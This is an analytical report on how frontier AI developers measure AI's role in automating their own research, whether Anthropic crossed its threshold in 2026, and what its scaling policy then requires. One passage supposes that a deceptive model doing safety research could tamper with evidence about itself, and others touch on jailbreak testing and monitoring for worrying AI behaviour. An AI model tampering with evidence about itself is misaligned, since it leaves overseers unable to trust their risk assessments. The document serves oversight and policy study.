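Even identical wording would not make the thresholds comparable, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all compare AI with their own researchers. The same model might be able to replace every team at a company with weak researchers but none at a company with excellent ones. The company with better researchers would then reach its threshold later, even though its model was just as capable and it had more computing power to exploit it. A common threshold would need a common reference group or a measure that does not depend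 on staff.

Differences between companies' thresholds can also weaken the stricter ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival has already released a similar one. The developer with the loosest threshold could therefore lower the standard for the others by releasing first. Meta's thresholds pose a similar problem because they depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which it no longer would once a competitor had matched it. This matters less for automated research, where the danger can start before anyone releases a model.

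OpenAI proposes basing shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Whether a developer could go beyond the first threshold would then depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

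Perplexity is hard to compare across companies partly because models read text in pieces called tokens, and each company divides text differently. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If a rival's model splits the same passage into twice as many tokens but gives the whole passage the same probability, its perplexity is √10, or about 3.2. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character, and could agree on a secret text that nobody had trained on. The score would still be a proxy for danger, as LiveCodeBench was for Magic, and developers would have to keep checking whether it still tracked that danger.

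The European code and California's law both leave each company to set its own thresholds, though the code requires at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki thinks company frameworks may eventually have to become widely mandated standards, with a role for outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

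Developers could agree on what to report before they agree on a threshold. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* already calls for common measurements. If every company published how long its recent generations of models took to build, and what share of the research AI did, anyone could apply both OpenAI's fivefold test and Anthropic's doubling test to either company. Companies would resist publishing these figures because they reveal how fast each company is moving. Companies could also still dispute whether AI or extra processors had sped up their work, but rivals and regulators would be using the same figures.

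One advantage of having several thresholds is that a single bad measure cannot mislead every developer at once. The company with the most sensitive trigger can warn the rest, but this helps only if the others have a reason to respond. OpenAI's two levels depend entirely on its own models and researchers, so Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold did not trigger either level.

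## Measuring whether AI does the work of a research team

Applying Anthropic's doubling test or OpenAI's fivefold test requires measuring the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic's test also requires estimating what the pace would be without AI's help. Both are hard to do. Developers mostly publish figures that are easier to collect, such as how much code their models write or how long a task the models can finish. These figures can rise steeply while research as a whole speeds up only a little.

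### The share and the amount of code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only code that went into production. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because the company's records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated.

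Claude can write a high share of a team's code without the team achieving more. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand. If Claude starts writing 800 of those lines, its share is 80%, and the team produces the same amount of code as before but has time to spare. If the team keeps writing all 1,000 lines and Claude adds 4,000 lines of dashboards that nobody uses, Claude's share is also 80%.

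The amount of code is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, partly because AI may write more lines to do the same job. METR researcher Kwa (2026) reports that in a trial METR ran in early 2025, developers' finished changes were longer when they could use AI, plausibly 1.22 to 2.57 times as long.

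Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. If Anthropic would never have assigned that work to anyone, the fixes were useful but did not save it four years of labour.

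People also have to check the code that models write, and Anthropic found that human review became a new bottleneck as the amount of code grew. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website.

### Speed on a set task

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

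The figure of 52 depends heavily on how slow the starting code was. For example, finished code that runs in one minute is a 52-fold speed-up over code that takes 52 minutes, but only a 13-fold speed-up over code that takes 13. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the number as a speed-up of real training, and gives more weight to how the models compare with each other and with the human. Those comparisons are fair evidence that Claude overtook skilled people at this task within a year, at least when the people have only a working day.

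Anthropic has also tested a group of Claude agents on a task closer to real research, an open problem in AI safety that asks, roughly, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matches the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matches a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

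The agents had roughly ten times as many hours as two people working an ordinary week, though this matters less if agents are cheap to run and can work in parallel. A more serious limitation is that their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents did not have to decide which problem was worth a week's work or what would count as solving it. A real research team has to make both decisions.

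### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend.

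The unit is easy to understand, but a model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length. An employer may not know which half, so the model can't necessarily replace someone for 12 hours. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because the model was near the limit of what METR's existing tasks can measure. A research team's projects often last months, far beyond that limit.

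Test tasks also differ from real ones. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can "both overstate and understate deployed capability" (quoted in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026), because test designers prefer tasks that they can specify precisely and grade automatically. A model may do better on a test than at work, where instructions are rarely as clear. It may also do worse on the test, because at work a colleague can answer a question that would otherwise end the attempt.

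OpenAI looked at real tasks from its own researchers instead. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort its researchers' requests by the time a person would have needed, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

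Anthropic similarly reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly finished the job without needing corrections, whereas OpenAI also counts tasks in which a person stepped in. If an agent completed four out of ten sessions alone and three more after a correction, its success rate would be 40% by Anthropic's rule and 70% by OpenAI's.

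AI systems judged the sessions at both companies. OpenAI also left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. This makes the remaining figures more reliable, but it may exclude much of the work that most resembles research, where people often don't know for weeks whether an idea was good.

### The share of research that AI leads

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has tried to list everything that goes into AI research. It divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic adapted the scale for its R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

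At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI leads, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached level 5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, drawing on Slack messages and other internal records.

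The index is closer to the replacement part of Anthropic's threshold than a share of code is, because it also covers work other than programming. But it can exaggerate change. Suppose Claude did 45% of every task in February and 55% in August. If "leads" meant doing more than half, the share of research Claude led would have jumped from 0% to 100%, even though people's share of the work had fallen only from 55% to 45%. The real rise from 1% to 26% could likewise combine large improvements with many tasks that only just qualified as led by Claude.

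The index also doesn't measure speed. A company could let AI lead every task and finish its research no faster because experiments still had to wait for processors.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's categories, but it measured how much text its coding agents produced for each kind of work. The agents' output grew in every category between January and August, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This is weak evidence that people still do the planning, since a decision to drop a project may take far less text than a program. OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in its research organisation. This ratio measures effort, so it includes time that agents spend on failed work.

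### Judgment about what to try next

If people still set the direction of research, the most important question may be how well AI could do that. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour that turned out badly. It gave models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview.

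The person had chosen badly at these moments, which made it easier for the models to suggest something better. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestion only about 20% of the time. A researcher who makes good and bad choices equally often would therefore have the better idea more often than Mythos Preview. Anthropic reasonably calls the result an early signal, since it is stronger evidence that models are improving at research judgment than that they already match the staff.

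An outside test was less encouraging. CRUX, a Princeton-based project whose leaders include Kapoor and Narayanan, gives agents long, messy jobs and has people study the records of the agents' work. In its first study, an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, including $25 for development, according to MINT Research. In the second study, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, agents worked on research questions from two unpublished papers, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

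Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their question differently. But these authors knew the subject and had no stake in Anthropic's figures. The study also shows how a model can lead the engineering without producing research that an expert would accept. Such a project could still score highly on an index that counts tasks.

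### How much more the staff achieve

Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway.

Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, and a 2025 trial by METR gives good reason for caution. Experienced open-source developers in the trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for, so it could compare their speed with and without it. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. It does not show that Anthropic's staff are slower with AI, because the developers in the trial had older models and less practice with them.

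Kwa tried to work out uplift from the eightfold rise in code instead. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model:

uplift = M^β

- M is how many times more code a researcher produces, here 8.
- β (beta) is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, here 0.5.

The result is √8, or about 2.8, which is more than the basic bottleneck formula allows. If every project needed a fixed amount of code for each hour of thinking, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their output, including code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code, so either they changed how they work, for example by testing more ideas in code, or much of the new code is worth little.

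Kwa then varied how easily coding can take the place of other research work, but the answer hardly moved.

| Can coding replace other work? | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If coding is a poor replacement for other research work, researchers move on as soon as the code is done, so writing eight times as much code implies an enormous speed-up per hour of coding. If it is a good replacement, they spend nearly all day coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same amount of code. These effects nearly cancel out.

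The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. Kwa considers a version in which AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as necessary, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold and uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Help with reading, writing and planning experiments would raise the figure, while code that people produce because it is fun or easy would lower it.

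### Why more research labour is not the same as faster progress

Even an exact figure for uplift would not settle whether AI progress had doubled, because extra research labour adds less when ideas overlap and processors are limited. A toy model makes the difference clear:

pace = L^a

- L is the amount of research labour, including AI's help, compared with what the company would have without AI.
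- a is how strongly extra labour affects progress, between 0 and 1.

If a is 0.5, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times the labour. Nobody knows the right value of a, and the value chosen can determine whether a company has crossed a threshold. The last column below uses an uplift of 2.8, from the simplest version of Kwa's model.

| Value of a | Labour needed to double the pace | Pace if labour is 2.8 times as great |
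|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.1× | 1.4× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 1.7× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 1.8× |
| 0.8 | 2.4× | 2.3× |

Kwa takes the value of 0.55 from a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggests that the speed of research and development could be roughly labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power of 0.45. Under this formula, AI would double Anthropic's pace only when each researcher achieved about 3.5 times as much as before.

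This helps to explain how Anthropic could report a large increase in code but no doubling of its overall pace. It wrote in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview that AI's contribution was still "well short of" a sustained doubling, and that AI helped mostly with engineering rather than research judgment. Code output in the first quarter was 5.8 times its earlier level. Under Kwa's simplest model, that implies an uplift of 2.4, which Greenblatt's formula converts to about a 1.6-fold increase in pace. Kwa could not check Anthropic's estimate because the company has not published its method.

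Kwa also points out that research can speed up by much more than AI's help alone would explain. Suppose that over two years a developer acquires eight times as much computing power while uplift reaches 3.5. On Greenblatt's formula, its research would be 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help alone would barely double the speed, and the extra computing power would account for the rest. Whatever the cause, a safety team would have a fifth of the time to prepare for the next model. A test that isolates AI's contribution is therefore useful for detecting self-improvement, but a poor guide to how quickly safeguards have to be ready.

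### The missing year without AI

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI, because its researchers had Claude that year. The company can compare 2026 with an earlier year, but its staff, processors and ideas have changed too. OpenAI has the same difficulty. Its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as the use of coding agents grew, but its supply of computing power had also grown significantly.

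Any estimate of how much AI sped up research depends on how fast progress would have been without it. In a hypothetical case, a company's models improve by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, after it has tripled its computing power. One analyst thinks that new ideas get harder to find, so without AI the extra processors would only have kept the pace at 10. On this view, AI doubled the pace. Another analyst thinks the processors alone would have raised it to 16, in which case AI made progress only 1.25 times as fast. The analysts agree on every observation, and more data on how fast the models improved would not show which view is right.

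The usual remedy is a randomised trial, in which a company could withhold its newest model from half its research teams for two months and compare the results. But METR found that it could no longer run such a trial properly because developers had become so attached to AI. Even if a company were willing to run one, the trial would measure uplift, not overall progress. Teams without the model would benefit from the other teams' discoveries, and the faster teams might take processors that the others needed.

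It is even harder to establish whether AI's help will lead to further acceleration. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. This could be called rapid growth, but the proportional increase fell from 130% to about 40%. The 8-times figure may cover only part of the quarter, and the amount of code is only an indirect measure of research progress. To show that AI research is accelerating itself, Anthropic would need evidence that each better model speeds up work on the next one by more than the growing difficulty of that work slows it down.

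### The verdicts of November 2026

The most thorough outside attempt to measure the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR interviewed employees and examined internal data that Anthropic supplied from mid-August to late October. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

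This is close to Anthropic's threshold but not identical to it. The threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, while Claude does best at well-specified tasks, so a doubling on those tasks could exaggerate the overall change. The comparison with a year earlier, however, may understate AI's effect, because Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude in autumn 2025. If AI had sped them up by then, twice that pace would be more than twice the pace without AI.

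METR's view of the cause also relies on judgment. Much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR says that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Evidence this uncertain may still meet the threshold, which requires only that automation *plausibly* explains a substantial part of the doubling.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, partly on the basis of future models. METR's assessment appears to be the latest from outside the company. Together with Anthropic's announcement, it makes a good case that the company has met the acceleration condition, or soon will. The announcement alone would be weaker evidence, because investors might see faster research as a commercial advantage.

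The evidence that the replacement condition has been met is much weaker. In July Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff, and in August it rated none of its research as fully autonomous. OpenAI's figures do not support full replacement at that company either. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It gives no estimate of its overall speed-up that an outsider could compare with its fivefold test.

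### Which measurements outsiders could repeat

Outsiders can repeat the tests that say least about a company's overall pace more easily than the ones that bear directly on it.

| Measurement | What an outsider would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share or amount of code | The company's code records | Telling useful code from padding |
| Speed on a set task | The model, the starting code and the correctness checks | The company may be using a better model internally |
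| Length of tasks | The model and a set of tasks that people have timed | Creating tasks long enough for new models |
| Research on unpublished questions | The model, computing power and willing authors | Each project takes experts a lot of time |
| Share of research that AI leads | Internal messages and documents, and a fixed rating method | Confidentiality, and deciding how much each task counts |
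| Uplift | People willing to do some of their work without AI | Few volunteers, and they may not resemble the company's staff |
| Overall pace | Test results for internal models over several generations | Separating AI's help from extra processors and staff |

Anthropic has urged other developers to regularly publish figures like its automation index, using a public method that would allow comparisons over time and perhaps between companies, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. A common method would be an improvement, but it would need to keep the same rater as well as the same scale, because a company that switched to a more generous model as judge could report more automation without any change in its research. People outside the company could check for this by grading a random sample of the same records.

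Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to its own risk teams'. They could repeat the measurements that depend on private records, but readers might still have to take their word for the results. Anthropic let METR's reviewers state their main conclusions freely in their assessment, but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check whether AI caused the doubling.

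## What a crossed threshold obliges a company to do, and who decides

Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its research threshold. Under its current policy, crossing the threshold obliges the company to carry out several safety projects, and to delay its work only in certain situations that depend on its rivals. Anthropic did not have to stop training or releasing models when it made the announcement. Until February 2026, the policy implied that the company would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

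### What Anthropic promises on its own

Anthropic's policy lists five things the company will do at the threshold, whatever other developers do:

- Security research: complete "moonshot" projects that explore unusual ways of protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers.
- Logging: keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems.
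- Alignment assessments: examine Claude's tendencies systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings, and test whether the assessment methods can be fooled.
- Attacks on its own safeguards: become better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's restrictions, than everyone in its bug bounty programmes combined.
- Reporting: publish progress and findings in its Risk Reports, subject to outside review.

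Most of these duties require effort but do not guarantee any particular level of safety. Anthropic could finish a moonshot project, learn that the idea does not work, and still have kept its promise, even though a foreign intelligence service could steal the model as easily as before. The logging duty is firmer because an auditor could check whether the records exist and whether anyone acts on them.

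The duty to find jailbreaks is the easiest to check because it includes a comparison. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company fulfilled this duty on 6 October, before the target date of 1 January 2027, by comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September. But those bounties covered only the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, while the policy's duty covers safeguards in general. A system that is good at getting past a biology filter may not do as well against other safeguards, such as a filter for cyberattacks.

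Anthropic also finished this work five weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold. The work already had a deadline in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's public list of safety goals, so crossing the threshold did not prompt it. The roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, and Anthropic can change them, although it says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

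### What it recommends to the industry

The policy's recommendations for all frontier developers are much more demanding, because they concern results. At the research threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that:

- nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, has become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models;
- malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause one either;
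- the models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

The rule on insiders also covers the chief executive. If a senior engineer used an unrestricted internal model to design a weapon, the logs should reveal what the engineer did under Anthropic's own plan. The recommendation would require Anthropic to show beforehand that its controls would prevent such an engineer from getting significant help.

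In its recommendation on dangerous goals, Anthropic warns that by this stage AI may do much of the research behind a company's risk assessment. A deceptive model could then tamper with the evidence about itself, so Anthropic calls for very high standards of proof.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. As one indication of how far away they are, it said in its filings that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News.

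### When rivals' behaviour requires a delay

Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the research threshold) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The delay ends early if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. For example, if its lead were four months and the safeguards needed ten, it could resume with six months of safety work unfinished.

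Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk, it will match or exceed those competitors' overall level of safety and delay its own work until it does.

The third promise applies even without a highly capable model. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but it need not delay anything in the meantime.

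The table shows when Anthropic would have to delay a highly capable model that lacked adequate safeguards.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it contains the risk or loses its lead |
| Two will, and both have contained the risk | Yes, until its safeguards match theirs |
| Two will, and only one has contained the risk | No |
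| It cannot tell | It has to use its judgment |

Under its policy, Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one rival is careless, because the company argues that if careful developers stop, careless ones set the pace. But a developer is also most tempted to cut corners when it is in a close race with a careless rival, and in that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

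The last row is probably closest to the situation at the end of 2026. Anthropic based its November finding on models it expects to build, so it may well be about to have a highly capable one. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic has a clear lead. OpenAI's plan to have an automated researcher by March 2028 suggests that it is some way behind, but OpenAI could finish sooner, and the plan is not evidence about Google's progress. To establish a lead, Anthropic would need to know how fast its rivals' research is moving, and they do not publish that.

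### The pause in the earlier policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on a lead over competitors. Under an April 2025 copy of the policy, Anthropic could deploy a model approaching the next level of danger only if the model was far enough below the threshold or the stronger safeguards were already in place.

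Anthropic's old rule was less firm than Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* suggests. The article describes a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training unless it was certain that the AI was safe, but Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI point out that a footnote had always contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to act.

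Both the old and new policies allow for careless rivals. The old policy required Anthropic to justify lowering its safeguards, while under the new one it keeps its existing safeguards and must adopt stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have them too.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks it would be a mistake for a careful company to stop alone, because some developers close behind would see an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting. Anthropic's long uncertainty about biological weapons suggested to him that a company might spend years without clear evidence either way. A pause during that time could look like a false alarm.

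Karnofsky's other reasons concern the old policy's effects inside the company. The policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves at levels of ability that Anthropic's leaders thought AI could reach within two years. He saw no way to achieve this in time without stopping AI development, possibly for years. The goal was so remote that staff worked towards it with less urgency than they had brought to blocking jailbreaks, which was difficult but possible. He expects goals that the company can reach to be more effective.

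He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because concluding that they had could have badly damaged the company. He doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They compare three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because the escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot.

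They also point out that Anthropic gave up a way to show that it considered the danger serious. A pause would have been a credible signal because it would have been expensive. A Risk Report in which the company admits to high risk but defends a release will not get the same attention. Karnofsky's comparison with crying wolf is a fair reply when the evidence is weak, but not when a company has good evidence and needs others to believe it.

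Williams and Freund add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain level. Neither promise would require Anthropic to stop while rivals continued.

Zvi Mowshowitz is more concerned about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks how far the company broke its promises and how far it had benefited from people who relied on them. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and hold the company to it. If he remembers correctly, the footnote is a weak defence, because people who judged the company by what its employees told them had little reason to look for an exception. Anyone who took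 a job there because of the promise cannot undo that decision.

### The incentive not to find a threshold crossed

The pressure Karnofsky describes would affect any company that judges its own threshold. Suppose a company weighs the cost of a duty against the damage it would suffer if it ignored a real danger. It will declare the threshold crossed when:

p × D > C

- p is the probability that its AI has really crossed the threshold.
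- D is the damage the company would avoid by acting in time.
- C is the cost of the duty.

The company therefore needs p to exceed C ÷ D. If D is $10 billion, the standard of proof changes with the duty as follows.

| Duty | Cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report | $0.1 billion | 1% |
| Delay the next model briefly | $2 billion | 20% |
| Stop for several months | $8 billion | 80% |
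| Stop for a year | $12 billion | Never |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the company is honest about p. Wishful thinking would make the problem worse. A company would have a larger D and act sooner if it also counted harm to the public or faced heavy penalties for hiding a crossing.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion in purchases and leases due in the year to September 2027, or almost $6 billion a month, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic would still have to pay this if it paused development, though not all of it would be wasted, because customers would keep using the existing models.

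Incentives matter most when the evidence is close to the threshold, as it was in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold requires a doubling, so an honest company could have concluded either way. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and Zinner reports that METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

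In November Anthropic nevertheless declared that it had. Karnofsky's argument would predict this once the duties had become light, but this is only one case, and the company had other reasons to make the declaration. It appeared in a share prospectus, where leaving out an important fact can lead to lawsuits. Faster research may also appeal to investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the filing's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

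Lighter duties make a company more likely to judge honestly whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they also protect people less if it has. Mowshowitz expects companies to rely on their own sense of danger whatever the duties are. He thinks a developer will change or find a way to ignore a threshold if the model that crosses it seems harmless, and will act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. He would still like companies to honour thresholds they think should not count. Otherwise a threshold adds little to the judgment the company would have made without it.

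### Who makes the finding

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy, approve each Risk Report. The report must discuss whether the company has crossed its thresholds. The two also decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to development and deployment. The officer settles questions about what the policy means.

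Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that exists to protect the company's public mission, can also act as a check. They usually receive the report only after it has been approved, but they must approve it themselves if the decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks its competitors already create. A second opinion is sensible in that case because the argument could be used to justify almost any decision to go ahead.

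The same two executives propose changes to the policy. The board must approve these changes but only has to consult the Trust. According to Observer, the structure Anthropic proposed for its stock-market listing would let the Trust elect most of the board and give Amodei and his six co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not a specialist in AI safety.

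Amodei therefore helps decide whether the company has crossed its threshold, helps propose the threshold's wording, and shares control of most shareholder votes. Nobody outside the company can overrule the finding, whereas the expert panel in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft could have overruled OpenAI's. Employees have some protection if they object. At least 200 of them must receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm also checks compliance, but only with the policy's main procedures.

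### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must commission an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Neither condition alone requires a review. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets both conditions.

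The second exception makes sense if outsiders have the time and expertise to check a long technical report. The first is harder to justify because the public also has to rely on Anthropic's word that the model is below the threshold. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review in any case, but the review can be private.

If a review is compulsory, Anthropic has to give the reviewers everything it can legally share and ask for public comments within 30 days. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. They have to keep trade secrets confidential but are otherwise free to publish their criticisms.

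The reviews of the August report were voluntary, and their terms varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the review of automated research, Anthropic could again redact confidential material, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered.

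Anthropic's policy does not oblige it to withdraw a conclusion when a reviewer disagrees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold. This fits METR's description of the threshold as an early warning, which a company can reach before its models become dangerous.

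Outsiders can also apply the published wording themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's public assessment to reach the same conclusion as Anthropic, four days before the company did and without seeing the unredacted evidence. Her post did not oblige Anthropic to act, but it would have made a denial harder to defend.

### What caused the pauses of 2026

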